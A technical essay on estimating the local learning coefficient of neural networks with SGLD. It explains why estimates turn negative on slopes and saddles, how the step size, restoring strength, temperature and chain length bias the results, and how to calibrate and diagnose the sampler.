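g² > (h/t) · (th + γ)/(th + 2γ).

The last fraction falls from 1 to ½ as γ grows from zero to infinity, so raising γ lowers the slope at which the estimate turns negative. With h = 1 and t = 1,000, the threshold slope is 0.032 for a weak pull and 0.022 for a strong one. A checkpoint with a slope of 0.03 would give a small positive estimate at γ = 1 and a negative one at γ = 10,000. In a single direction, raising γ cannot turn a negative estimate positive.

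With several directions, changing γ can change the estimate's sign, because the weak and strong limits weight the directions differently. Under a weak pull, the sign depends on whether d/2 exceeds t times the height above the floor, and this height depends heavily on directions that have a slope but little curvature. Under a strong pull, it depends on whether tr(H)/2 exceeds t‖g‖², and the trace depends mostly on the stiffest directions. Suppose one direction has h = 1,000 and no slope, while a second has h = 0.01 and a slope of 0.1, again with t = 1,000. The estimate is about −495 at γ = 1 and about +0.24 at γ = 1,000,000. Neither is close to 1, the LLC at the minimum of this loss. If a researcher raised γ until the estimate turned positive, the stiff direction's contribution would mask the effect of the slope.

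### Positive estimates can be wrong too

Suppose we add 99 more directions to the example in the table, all with curvature 1 and no slope. At weak γ each contributes 0.5, for a total of 49.5. The sloped direction still contributes −4.5, so the estimate is 45, compared with 50 at the minimum. We can't detect the problem from the estimate alone, because a checkpoint at the exact minimum of a bowl with 90 weights would produce the same value.

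The error depends on the temperature as well as the checkpoint. Here the height is 0.005 and t is 1,000, so the error is −5. At t = 72,400, the same checkpoint would have an error of −362, and the estimate would be about −312.

In Cai's experiments with small image classifiers, estimates went from clearly wrong to plausible in this way. Cai trained five networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and ran the standard estimator at every epoch with t = 10,000. At random initialization the average estimate was −15,513. Dividing by t shows that the sampled weights had an average loss about 1.55 below the checkpoint's loss of 2.30, so the sampler was in effect training the network. The estimate was −3,161 after one epoch, −3.3 after eight, +14.8 after nine and 373 by epoch 100. It was small at epoch 9 because the sampled weights happened to have about the same average loss as the checkpoint.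 The estimate would have passed through small values between −15,513 and 373 whatever the networks' degeneracy was at the time, so there is no reason to think that the networks were exceptionally simple at epoch 9.

The total estimate can also be positive when some parts of a network contribute negatively. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 147 when the sampler could move all the weights in one block of a small network, but an estimate below zero when it could move only a single inactive unit. In the quadratic model, this could happen if the unit's contribution were negative and the rest of the block made a larger positive contribution. Sampling error could also explain this, because the single-unit estimate did not converge.

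One way to deal with the slope is to let the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient at the checkpoint, as in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a report from a 2023 hackathon. In the quadratic model, this removes the slope term because g·x is zero for every allowed displacement. It also removes one direction, so in the example with 100 directions it would give 49.5, much closer to 50 than the unrestricted 45. The hackathon participants found that with the restriction, the estimates more robustly tracked how networks moved from memorizing sums to computing them. But they also changed the temperature, and they had no known correct value to compare the estimates with during training. When the loss is no longer quadratic, the gradient turns as the sampler moves, and directions at right angles to the original gradient can lead downhill again. The restriction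 also doesn't remove negative curvature in the remaining directions.

### Saddles

At a saddle every slope term vanishes, but at least one direction has negative curvature. The curvature term for such a direction is

−t|h| / (2(γ − t|h|)),

which is negative whenever the formula applies. With h = −1, t = 1,000 and γ = 2,000, it equals −0.5, exactly cancelling one direction of strong positive curvature at weak γ. The mechanism differs from that of a slope. The cloud of samples still has its centre at the checkpoint, but it spreads along a ridge that falls away on both sides, so the samples have a lower average loss than the checkpoint.

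The formula requires γ > t|h|. As γ falls towards this limit, the restoring term exceeds the negative curvature by less and less, and the cloud stretches. In the same example, the contribution is −5 at γ = 1,100 and −50 at γ = 1,010. At γ = 1,000 and below, the quadratic model has no stationary distribution, because the density no longer falls off with distance in that direction. A chain on such a loss would drift away faster and faster. Cai points out that the density for the real loss may still exist, since a real loss does not fall forever. But the samples then depend on the shape of the loss at the bottom of the slope, which the Hessian at the saddle does not describe.

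The usual values of γ are far below the limit. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when chains fall to lower loss or diverge. With a million examples and the standard temperature, γ = 10 can hold the sampler at a saddle only if the negative curvature is weaker than about 0.00014. For anything steeper, the estimate depends on how far the chain slides before it stops. A badly chosen step size can also make chains leave points with zero gradient. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), this happened to some chains that started at such points with relatively high loss, and they dropped to a different, lower-loss state during sampling. Smaller steps helped but required longer chains.

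A very strong pull (large γ) makes a saddle hard to detect. For the loss w₁² − w₂², the curvatures are 2 and −2, so the trace is zero and the leading term at large γ disappears. With t = 1,000, the estimate is −0.33 at γ = 4,000 but −0.000004 at γ = 1,000,000, which could be mistaken for the estimate at a completely flat point.

As with slopes, many upward directions can mask a downward one. With t = 1,000 and γ = 2,000, 99 directions of curvature 1 contribute one sixth each, or 16.5 in total. Adding one direction of curvature −1 lowers the estimate to 16, while adding a hundredth upward direction instead would raise it to 16.7. A saddle and a minimum can therefore give almost the same positive estimate.

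If a negatively curved direction also has a slope, the two effects reinforce each other. With h = −1, g = 0.1, t = 1,000 and γ = 2,000, the direction contributes −15.5 to the estimate, whereas the same slope with h = +1 contributes −2.6.

### Where the quadratic model stops applying

Hitchcock and Hoogland object to the common picture of a network's posterior as a set of isolated Gaussian peaks, and the quadratic model is a version of that picture. For any loss, the estimate equals t times the average height of the samples above the floor, minus t times the height of the checkpoint above the same floor. The second term needs no assumption about the shape of the loss. The quadratic model only predicts the first term, and its prediction can be wrong in several ways.

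The quadratic model misses directions where the loss rises without any curvature at the minimum. For the loss w⁴, the second derivative at zero is zero, so the model predicts an estimate of 0, while the LLC is 1/4. For w₁²w₂², the Hessian is zero at the origin, so the model again predicts 0, although the LLC is 1/2. Cai solved the second case exactly with the restoring term included. At t = 10,000 and γ = 1/4, the estimate at the origin is 0.43. It approaches 1/2 only logarithmically as t grows, and with γ = 1 it would reach 0.45 only at t of about 54 million.

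How much the quadratic model can miss depends on the rank of the Hessian, the number of directions with nonzero curvature. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, a forum post, discusses this relationship. At a minimum with d weights and rank r, the LLC is at least r/2, which is the quadratic model's answer at weak γ. In each of the other d − r directions, the loss rises no faster than a fourth power, because a cube would be negative on one side of the minimum. Each of these directions can therefore add up to 1/4 to the LLC. For a network with a million weights and a Hessian of rank 1,000, the quadratic answer would be 500, but the LLC could be anywhere from 500 to about 250,000.

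The quadratic model can also fail away from the minimum because the gradient and Hessian at the checkpoint may not describe the loss where the samples end up. In the w⁴ example, with t = 1,000 and a negligible restoring term, the quadratic formula gets the sign of the expected estimate right at both w = 0.1 and w = 0.3, but not the size. At w = 0.1, the loss has a slope of 0.004 and a curvature of 0.12, from which the formula predicts 0.43. The true value is 1/4 − 0.1 = 0.15. At w = 0.3, the formula predicts −4.9 and the true value is −7.85.

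The local Hessian can suggest a saddle where there is none. Cai ran a toy chain on the loss w₁²w₂² with the restoring term centred at (0.2, 0.2), t = 10,000 and γ = 1/4. The Hessian at that point has eigenvalues of 0.24 and −0.08, so the quadratic model would need a γ above 800 and predicts that the chain will diverge at 1/4. But this loss has no saddles, because it is never negative and its gradient is zero only where the loss is zero. The actual density is well behaved, and according to Cai, t times the average sampled loss is 0.43. The loss at (0.2, 0.2) is 0.0016, or 16 when multiplied by t, so the standard estimator, which subtracts the loss at the checkpoint, would return about −15.6. Losses that depend on products of weights are common in neural networks, since each layer multiplies the output of the one before, so negative curvature at a checkpoint is poor evidence that training has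 stopped at a saddle.

The strong-γ formula is less vulnerable to these problems. For any smooth loss, a large enough γ keeps the samples so close to the checkpoint that the gradient and Hessian there describe the loss at every sample. Ji and colleagues confirmed this for Pythia-1B with random displacements small enough to preserve the model's predictions. When they displaced the weights by about 2.5% of their typical size, the average rise in loss was within 0.04% of its quadratic approximation in the median case.

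But the standard sampler does not stay in that region. Ji and colleagues found that, at the usual settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they made the restoring term strong enough to prevent this, the samples followed the prior and the loss had practically no influence on them. They also compared SGLD estimates for individual components with measurements of local geometry across training. After controlling for the other measurements, the estimates were correlated with the quartic part of the loss (partial rank correlation 0.50) but had almost no relationship with the Hessian trace (−0.07). These results do not test the slope formula itself, because their altered loss has no slope at the checkpoint. They do suggest that, for a large model at the usual settings, plugging the checkpoint's gradient and Hessian into the quadratic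 formula would not reliably correct the estimate.

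## Choosing the step size, restoring strength, temperature and chain length

The formulas for slopes and saddles assume a chain that samples its density exactly, so their only settings are the temperature and the restoring strength. A real chain also has a finite step size and stops after some thousands of steps, and both choices affect the estimate. Researchers use very different values. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Its chains use a step size 2,500 times larger than the one Lau and colleagues used for their largest linear networks.

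| Network | Step size ε | nβ | γ | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 1,000 weights (Lau and colleagues) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8,700 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Deep linear, about 100 million weights (Lau and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 72,400 | 1 | 50,000 |
| ResNet18 image classifier (Lau and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,600 | 1 | 2,500 to 3,000 |
| Transformer, 2.65 million weights (Carroll and colleagues) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 30 | 0.01 | 4,000 |

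The step sizes differ less than they seem to. Without the noise and the restoring term, an SGLD step is a gradient descent step with learning rate εnβ/2, which is between about 0.0005 and 0.002 in all four rows. A researcher who lowers nβ can therefore usually raise ε in proportion. Here t stands for nβ, g for the gradient at the checkpoint and H for the Hessian.

### Step size

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the chain does not reach equilibrium during the run, and the estimate at a minimum of the loss is too low. If the steps are too large, the samples spread too widely and the estimate is too high, or the chain diverges.

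Cai calculated the effect of large steps exactly for the loss u², whose LLC is 1/2. Cai's noise has variance 2η, so η = ε/2, and the step size enters the result through a = ηnβ. If we ignore the restoring term, which is very weak here, each step replaces u with (1 − 2a)u plus noise. At equilibrium the variance V of u satisfies V = (1 − 2a)²V + 2η, so V = 1/(2t(1 − a)). Multiplying by t gives the estimate:

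λ̂ = 1/(2(1 − a)).

The formula gives 0.526 at a = 0.05, 0.556 at a = 0.1 and 1 at a = 0.5, the last of which is twice the correct value. At a = 1 each step reverses the sign of u without reducing its magnitude, and the chain diverges. Cai's simulated chains gave 0.528 at a = 0.05 and 0.555 at a = 0.1.

For a direction with curvature h, the same calculation gives 1/(2(1 − εth/4)), so the chain is stable only if εth is below 4. The stiffest direction sets this limit. A direction needs about 2/(εth) steps to approach equilibrium, so the flattest directions determine how long the chain must run. If εth is 0.2 in the stiffest direction, that direction's contribution is about 5% too high and settles in about ten steps. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the curvature needs about 100,000 steps, more than any chain in the table, so the same estimate can overcount the stiff directions and largely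 miss the flat ones.

Adaptive samplers reduce this problem by giving each weight its own step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland favored one of them, RMSPropSGLD, in their benchmark, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* uses a sampler of this kind. Furman and Lau demonstrated the benefit of separate step sizes on a small ReLU network. They rescaled two adjacent layers in opposite directions, which leaves the network's function and its LLC unchanged but makes some directions much stiffer than others. The estimate stayed the same as they varied the scaling factor over eight orders of magnitude, but they had set the step sizes by hand to match the rescaling. A single step size for all weights would have had to be prohibitively small. In an ordinary network nobody knows the right scaling, so an adaptive sampler must infer it from the gradients. On a slope,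 those gradients include the slope itself, so RMSPropSGLD takes smaller steps in steep directions than it would at a minimum, and a run of fixed length slides less far downhill.

Minibatch noise also inflates the estimate. If the minibatch gradient has standard deviation s along some direction, it multiplies the variance of the total noise in each step by 1 + εt²s²/4 along that direction. At a minimum of the loss, the direction's contribution to the estimate grows by the same factor. A larger minibatch reduces s, and a smaller ε reduces the effect of a given s.

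#### A sweep that starts away from the minimum

Cai also varied the step size for the earlier toy chain that starts at (0.2, 0.2) on the loss u²v², with t = 10,000 and γ = 1/4. Cai ran the chains for 100,000 steps and discarded the first 30%. The estimates below use the true minimum loss, zero, as the reference loss. Exact sampling would give an estimate of 0.430.

| a | Average estimate over five chains | Standard deviation |
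|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.296 | 0.246 |
| 0.01 | 0.354 | 0.079 |
| 0.05 | 0.398 | 0.042 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.068 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.138 |

The smallest step gives a large overestimate because the chains start where t times the loss is 16 and, with such small steps, are still descending when the run ends. Lau and colleagues warn that small steps lead to underestimates, but their warning applies to chains that start at a minimum. Gradient descent without noise over the same steps would give about 4.2. The standard estimator would return about −12.7 here instead of the −15.6 expected with exact sampling, so the unfinished descent would make its error look smaller.

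The largest steps can also give misleading estimates. At a = 0.5 the estimate of 0.520 is close to 1/2, the LLC of this loss, but Cai classes this setting as severely unstable. The variance estimator, applied to the same chains, gave 3.07 with a standard deviation of 4.90. The instability arises away from the starting point. The curvature across the valley at (0, v) is 2v², so the chain is stable there only while |v| is below 1/√a, or about 1.4 at a = 0.5, and the restoring term lets v spread to about 2. The Hessian at (0.2, 0.2) does not reveal this problem, since its largest eigenvalue is only 0.24, which would allow an a of up to about 8. Cai chose a = 0.05 because the estimates varied least between chains, and presents it as a working choice for this problem only.

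On a slope with constant curvature, a larger step size widens the spread of the samples at equilibrium but does not move their centre. It therefore raises the curvature term and leaves the slope term unchanged. The slope lowers the estimate, so the two errors can cancel. In the earlier example, there are 100 directions with curvature 1, one of which has a slope of 0.1, with t = 1,000 and a weak restoring term. Exact sampling gives 45, while the LLC at the minimum is 50. A step size of ε = 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ inflates the curvature terms by 10%, which raises the estimate to 50. A researcher who tuned ε until the estimate looked reasonable could not tell this result from a good measurement.

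### The acceptance diagnostic

Lau and colleagues recommend a numerical check on the step size, taken from MALA, the sampler that accepts or rejects each step. For a step from x to x′, MALA's acceptance probability is

min(1, π(x′)q(x|x′) / (π(x)q(x′|x))),

where π is the density to sample from and q(x′|x) is the density with which the sampler proposes x′ from x. As the steps shrink, the ratio approaches 1. Larger steps produce larger numerical errors and a lower average acceptance. SGLD never rejects a step, so here the value serves only as a measure of those errors. Lau and colleagues aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95, and suggest calculating it for only about one step in twenty to save time.

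Their preprint and Furman and Lau's paper both get the adjustment backwards, advising a larger step when acceptance is below the range and a smaller one when it is above. Low acceptance means the steps are too large, so reducing ε is the correct response. When acceptance is above 0.95, a larger ε would save computation.

Both papers print the log density as nβL_n(w), omitting the minus sign and the restoring term. It should be −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖². Their expression for q assumes noise of variance 2ε, but the SGLD noise has variance ε. Replacing ε with ε/2 in that expression makes it match the SGLD update.

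Acceptance depends on the combined error in all directions, so the same target is stricter for larger models. In a bowl with equal curvature in every direction and exact gradients, an average acceptance of 0.9 corresponds to an LLC estimate about 6% too high with 100 weights and about 0.3% too high with a million. This fits Furman and Lau's advice to retune the step size for each model size. Even within one size class, the same setting can work poorly for some networks. Lau and colleagues tuned the sampler once per class of linear networks, found low acceptance in some runs, and caution that the estimates from those runs may be poor. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* uses a separate step size for each group of critical points with similar loss.

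Good acceptance does not show that the chain has explored enough, because a chain that barely moves also has an acceptance probability close to 1. It also does not show whether the checkpoint is on a slope. On a straight slope with a negligible restoring term, the gradient is the same at both ends of every step, so the acceptance probability is exactly 1 at any step size, even if the chain is sliding steadily away from the checkpoint.

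### Restoring strength

When the chain starts at a minimum, the restoring term keeps it from drifting to other minima and limits its spread in flat directions. Lau and colleagues use a restoring strength of γ = 1 for both their linear networks and ResNet18. For problematic chains, they combine the recommended γ of 1 to 10 with a smaller step size ε and a chain long enough for the loss to level off.

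Within that range, the exact value of γ hardly matters in a direction that curves strongly upwards. With th = 1,000 and no slope, raising γ from 1 to 10 changes the direction's contribution from 0.4995 to 0.495. In a direction with a slope and no curvature, the equilibrium contribution is −t²g²/γ, so the same change reduces its magnitude tenfold. At a minimum, γ is therefore mostly a numerical aid, and any value much smaller than th gives nearly the same answer. On a slope, γ determines how far downhill the samples go, so changing it changes the quantity being measured.

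Cai varied the restoring strength γ on u²v², expressing it as a radius h = 1/√γ and keeping a at 0.05. The reference loss was again the true minimum. At h = 0.05 (γ = 400), the average estimate was 1.73. It fell to 0.49 at h = 0.1 and 0.33 at h = 0.2, then rose to 0.39 at h = 1 and stayed between 0.39 and 0.40 up to h = 50.

The value at h = 0.05 is high because the restoring term holds the samples partway up the side of the valley. The downhill and restoring pulls balance near (0.12, 0.12), where t times the loss is about 1.9. If the checkpoint's loss were the reference, the estimator would subtract 16 from every value in the sweep and return values between about −14 and −16.

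Cai warns against reading the flat stretch from h = 1 to h = 50 as evidence that γ has stopped mattering. Cai's approximate formula for a restoring term centred at the origin gives an equilibrium value that rises from about 0.41 at h = 1 to about 0.46 at h = 50. The chains were too short to show this rise. In a flat direction, noise alone spreads a weight by about √(ε × steps), which is 1 in these runs, so a restoring term that would allow a spread of 5 or 50 has almost no effect.

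In ResNet18 and Carroll and colleagues' transformer, as in the deep linear networks, the short run limits the spread more than the restoring term does. Over one run, a weight in a flat direction spreads by about 0.02 for ResNet18 and 0.45 for the transformer, while the restoring terms would allow spreads of 1 and 10. For ResNet18, γ would have to be well over 1,000 to noticeably limit the spread, so varying it between 1 and 10 would make little difference to a run of this length. Someone could easily mistake this insensitivity for evidence that the estimate does not depend on the choice of neighborhood.

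Carroll and colleagues also estimate LLCs throughout training, at checkpoints that may not be minima. They report stable estimates with sufficient calibration, particularly of the restoring strength. But with γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.00005, over 4,000 steps the restoring term pulls a weight back by only about 0.1% of its displacement. The restoring term is therefore unlikely to have stabilised their estimates. The high temperature and the short run are more plausible explanations.

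The choice of γ can also change the size of a trend. Cai varied the radius for the small MNIST classifiers, defining it relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint. Between epochs 40 and 100, the standard estimate rose by 48 at half the usual radius, 121 at the usual radius, 261 at twice and 417 at four times. The direction was the same in every trained network, but the size of the rise varied almost ninefold across these radii. Some of that variation may come from the sampler, because Cai kept the step size fixed while changing γ. No γ is correct on a slope, so it is sound to follow Cai's recommendation to fix the main radius before looking at the results and then repeat the measurement at several others.

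### Temperature

The theorem that Hitchcock and Hoogland restate allows β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀, not only the standard β₀ = 1. The estimate is still unbiased in the limit of large n, and the leading term in the bound on its variance is proportional to β₀. The theory therefore allows a somewhat higher temperature (a smaller β), but not a fixed nβ as n grows, because β would then shrink like 1/n rather than 1/log n.

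Carroll and colleagues used t = nβ = 30. Their training run draws 153.6 million sequences, and if n is that number, n/log n is about 8 million. At a minimum with λ = 100, the sampled weights have an average loss λ/t above the minimum, which would be 3.3 at t = 30 and 0.000012 at t = 8 million. An estimate at t = 30 therefore depends on the shape of the loss well above the minimum, and it need not match the exponent that defines the LLC.

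However, a high temperature has practical advantages. An error of 0.001 in the average loss shifts the estimate by 0.03 at t = 30, compared with 72 at the standard temperature for a million examples. A high temperature also reduces the effect of gradient noise. The factor εt²/4, which multiplies the variance of the minibatch gradient, is about 0.01 with Carroll and colleagues' settings and about 1 with those for ResNet18. Finally, a high temperature allows larger steps, which let the chain travel further in flat directions.

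Temperature matters even more on a slope, because the bias from the slope grows faster than the signal from the curvature by a factor of t. When the restoring term is weak, the signal approaches a constant as t increases, while the bias is −tΔ, where Δ is the checkpoint's height above the quadratic's minimum. When the restoring term is strong, the signal grows in proportion to t and the bias in proportion to t².

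In the earlier example of a single direction with curvature 1, slope 0.1 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.33 at t = 30, −4.5 at t = 1,000 and −361.5 at t = 72,400. A colder sampler (larger t) comes closer to the limit that defines the LLC, but the checkpoint then has to be closer to a minimum.

Raising the temperature reduces this bias but also removes some of the signal. A direction with curvature 0.01 and no slope contributes 0.499 at t = 72,400 but only 0.115 at t = 30, again with γ = 1. So estimates at t = 30 may include no negative values partly because the sampler responds less to both small curvatures and the slope. Near a minimum, it makes sense to use the largest nβ at which the chain is stable and equilibrates. Checkpoints on a slope have no such target, and estimates at two or three temperatures are more informative than a single one.

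### Chain length

At a minimum of the loss, a chain that is too short underestimates the LLC because the samples have not yet spread out. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until the sampled loss stops rising and then averaging only the later steps. Even a slow upward trend can mean a serious underestimate. For the linear networks and ResNet18, they discarded the first 90% of each chain. They add that extra steps take more time but do not reduce accuracy.

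This last point does not hold on a slope, where a longer chain can take the estimate further from the LLC. Consider the first step from the checkpoint. The gradient moves the weights by −(ε/2)tg, which lowers the loss by (ε/2)t‖g‖² to first order. The noise has variance ε in every direction and raises the average loss by (ε/2)tr(H). The expected change in loss is therefore

(ε/2)(tr(H) − t‖g‖²).

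The loss falls from the start if t‖g‖² exceeds tr(H). But under a strong restoring term, the equilibrium estimate is negative whenever t‖g‖² exceeds tr(H)/2. If t‖g‖² lies between these two thresholds, the loss first rises above its value at the checkpoint and later falls below it.

The thresholds differ because the samples' spread levels off sooner than their downhill drift. After k small steps under a strong restoring term, t times the expected rise in loss is

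(t/γ)(1 − s) [(1 + s)tr(H)/2 − t‖g‖²], with s = exp(−εγk/2).

At the start, s is 1, so the bracket is tr(H) − t‖g‖². As k grows, s approaches zero and the bracket approaches tr(H)/2 − t‖g‖². If t‖g‖² is three quarters of tr(H), the expression is positive until s falls to 1/2, which takes about 1.4/(εγ) steps, and negative after that.

When the restoring term is weak, the change can be much larger, because stiff directions equilibrate long before flat ones. In the earlier two-direction example, one direction has curvature 1,000 and no slope, and the other has curvature 0.01 and a slope of 0.1. With t = 1,000, γ = 1 and ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, t times the expected difference between the current loss and the checkpoint's loss changes over the chain as follows.

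| Steps taken | Value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | −0.47 |
| 10,000 | −9.4 |
| 1,000,000 | −422 |
| Equilibrium | −495 |

The stiff direction reaches its full contribution of about 0.5 within a few dozen steps. The chain then moves downhill along the other direction for hundreds of thousands of steps. After 100 steps the estimate is small and positive, like an ordinary estimate for a simple model, but it reflects only one of the two directions that make up the LLC of 1 at the minimum.

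When estimates are negative, Lau and colleagues suggest using smaller steps or a shorter chain, but warn that either can keep the sampler from exploring enough. If the estimate is negative because the loss slopes at the checkpoint, both changes work by ending the chain before the bias has built up. The estimate becomes positive, but the checkpoint is no closer to a minimum, and the result depends on when the researcher stopped the chain.

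A flat loss trace is not enough to show that the chain has reached equilibrium either. When t‖g‖² is about equal to tr(H), the upward and downward effects on the loss cancel at first, so the average loss barely changes even though the weights are still moving away. Cai suggests running more steps and comparing averages over several late portions of the chain. If these averages keep changing, the estimate is not yet stable at the chosen temperature and restoring strength.

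### A calibration procedure

Carroll and colleagues chose the step size ε and nβ together by running the estimator over a grid of values on a small subset of training runs and checkpoints. They plotted the estimate against ε and looked for a plateau, a range of step sizes over which the estimate barely changes. Among the settings on a plateau, they chose the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n, and then the largest ε, to keep the chains short. The sweep used chains with 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws, and led to nβ = 30 and ε = 0.00005, with γ = 0.01. For the final estimates, they ran eight chains with 2,500 burn-in steps and 1,500 draws, using minibatches of 1,024 sequences.

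Carroll and colleagues checked convergence in several ways. The Geweke diagnostic, which compares the average of the first 10% of a chain after burn-in with that of the last 50%, indicated that most chains were far from converged, but they disregarded it as too sensitive to tiny trends. They relied more on the difference between the same two averages as a percentage of the overall average, which was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. The effect of a given percentage drift in the loss depends on the temperature. If the average loss is 1, a 1% drift changes the estimate by only 0.3 at nβ = 30 but by about 720 at nβ = 72,400, so the same threshold should not be used for colder chains.

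A plateau is good evidence that the result does not depend strongly on the step size. A sweep can also reveal a straight slope, because early in a run the slope contributes −εt²‖g‖²k/2 to the estimate after k steps. This doubles when ε doubles, so there is no plateau. With Carroll and colleagues' final settings, the contribution averages about −73‖g‖² over the retained steps, compared with −90,000‖g‖² at equilibrium. But a sloped direction with enough curvature equilibrates during the run and gives a stable value that is too low. The plateau then shows that the chain has settled, even though the checkpoint may still be well above the minimum.

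Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for every run so that they could compare the estimates fairly, and accepted that some checkpoints might not have converged. Lau and colleagues likewise calibrated once for each set of ResNet18 experiments. Fixed settings avoid differences that come only from retuning, but the numerical error can still vary between checkpoints. For example, if the curvature of a stiff direction doubles during training, raising εth from 1 to 2, that direction's contribution to the estimate at a minimum of the loss rises from 0.67 to 1, although the correct value is 0.5 both times. The estimated LLC would then rise even though the true LLC hadn't changed.

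For checkpoints that may lie on a slope, the procedure needs a few additions:

1. Choose several checkpoints from across training, including early ones, where the loss is still falling quickly.
2. At each of them, sweep ε at several values of nβ and look for a plateau. Check that the average acceptance there is at least 0.9.
3. Using the checkpoints closest to a minimum, choose the largest nβ that has a plateau, then the largest ε on it.
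4. Double the chain length. If the estimate changes by more than the variation between chains, double it again. If the estimate keeps falling, the chain is probably sliding downhill, and shortening it will not fix the measurement.
5. Repeat the estimates with γ ten times larger and ten times smaller. If nothing changes, calculate γ × ε × steps. A value far below 1 means that the run was too short for the restoring term to matter in flat directions.
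6. Repeat them with nβ halved, doubling ε to keep the learning rate the same. Near a minimum, the estimate should change little. If it rises sharply, the height of the checkpoint above nearby weights is probably contributing a large negative term.
7. Use one group of settings for all checkpoints, and publish the step size, minibatch size, burn-in and chain length along with nβ and γ.

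## Finding out why an estimate is negative

The LLC of a minimum is never negative, so a negative estimate means that something has gone wrong. Dividing the estimate by nβ gives the difference between the average loss of the sampled weights and the reference loss. The estimate of about −3,161 for Cai's MNIST networks after one epoch means that the sampled weights had an average loss 0.316 below the checkpoint's. Either the chain actually reached weights with lower loss, or the reference loss was too high.

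Lau and colleagues describe two ways for a chain to find lower loss. The checkpoint may not be near a minimum, or the chain may start at a true minimum and wander to a lower region. In the first case the checkpoint can be on a slope or at a saddle, which produce different loss traces. As before, t is nβ, g is the gradient of L_n at the checkpoint and H is the Hessian.

### Reading the loss trace

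A loss trace plots the loss at each step of the chain. A plot used to diagnose a negative estimate should include the burn-in and a horizontal line at the reference loss. On a slope, much of the descent can happen during burn-in. If we plot only the last 10% of the chain, we may see only a flat trace below the line. Carroll and colleagues kept the burn-in on their plots and shaded it grey. A healthy trace starts at the line, rises above it and levels off.

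The table below compares a slope with a saddle in a single direction, with t = 1,000, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. The slope has g = 0.1 and curvature 1, and the saddle has g = 0 and curvature −1. Each value is t times the expected difference between the chain's current loss and the checkpoint's loss.

| Steps taken | Slope | Saddle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.43 | −0.05 |
| 100 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| 200 | −3.9 | −3.2 |
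| 500 | −4.5 | −72 |

On the slope, the loss falls fastest at the start and then levels off. It falls at about the same time in every chain, because the same gradient pushes them all in the same direction. At the saddle, the loss falls slowly at first and then faster, because there is no gradient until the noise has moved the weights off the ridge. Chains leave the saddle at different times and on either side. In a real network, the fall ends where the loss levels off, and the other directions raise the loss in both traces, which can hide the early part of the fall.

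When a chain leaves a true minimum, its loss first rises and stays level above the line for a while, as it normally would, and then drops. Some chains may drop early, some late and some not at all. If a chain settles around a new minimum whose loss is lower by Δ and whose LLC is λ′, its later samples give an estimate of about λ′ − tΔ. This is negative only if Δ is larger than λ′/t. If Δ is smaller, the estimate is positive, but it isn't the LLC of either minimum.

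Running the chain with full gradients and no added noise helps distinguish a slope from an escape. On a slope, the loss falls immediately, while at an exact minimum or an exact saddle the weights do not move.

If the reference loss is wrong, the trace looks normal but the line marking the reference loss is in the wrong place. In Cai's toy experiments, each loss evaluation has noise with a standard deviation of 0.002, and t is 10,000. Using a single evaluation as the reference would add an error with a standard deviation of 20 to an estimate that should be about 0.5, so almost half of the estimates would be negative. Averaging 64 evaluations would still leave an error with a standard deviation of 2.5.

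We can check for this by running the procedure with ε = 0. The weights never move, so the estimate should be zero apart from minibatch noise, and any larger deviation is due to an error in the reference loss. This check also catches cases where the two losses are computed differently. For example, a network with batch normalization can have different losses in training and evaluation mode, even with the same weights. Computing the checkpoint's loss on the same minibatches as the chain removes most of the noise, because the difficulty of each minibatch affects both losses.

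*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* recommends a related plot of the running LLC estimate after each step. Its examples include estimates that explode because the gradient term is too large, estimates that have not converged because ε is too small, and chains that escape to better optima because the restoring term is too weak. A late escape is easier to see in the raw loss, because a running average changes slowly. If the loss drops at step 4,000, the running average has moved by only a fifth of the drop by step 5,000.

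The same study resets the random number generator to the same seed at every checkpoint, so that all of them use the same noise and minibatches. This makes the LLC curve smoother, but it could also make chance escapes happen at similar steps at neighbouring checkpoints. Rerunning with new seeds helps identify the cause of a negative estimate, because one caused by a slope should persist, while one caused by an occasional escape may disappear.

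### Escaping chains in a toy model of superposition

The most detailed published example of negative estimates is in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues. The model is a small autoencoder that compresses six input features into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. Its 18 weights are the entries of a 2×6 matrix and six biases. Each column of the matrix can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. At many critical points of the loss, the tips of the longer arrows form a regular polygon with k corners, and Chen and colleagues call such a critical point a k-gon. A plus sign, as in 5⁺-gon, means that one of the leftover features has a positive bias.

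Chen and colleagues first estimated the LLC along 400 training runs, using the same sampler settings throughout: full-batch gradients, ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps. They could not tune the settings for each critical point because they could not predict which points a run would visit. The estimates were negative at highly degenerate critical points with high loss. The loss traces showed that this happened because some chains had dropped from the starting configuration to one with lower loss, which they attribute to a badly chosen step size.

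They note that the negative estimates were still in the right order, with higher values at less degenerate points. This is weak evidence that the estimator was measuring degeneracy. If several chains fall to the same low-loss region, their estimates are λ′ − tΔ with the same λ′, so the chain with the highest starting loss gets the lowest estimate. In this model, the critical points with higher loss also tend to have lower LLCs, so the starting losses alone could produce the right order.

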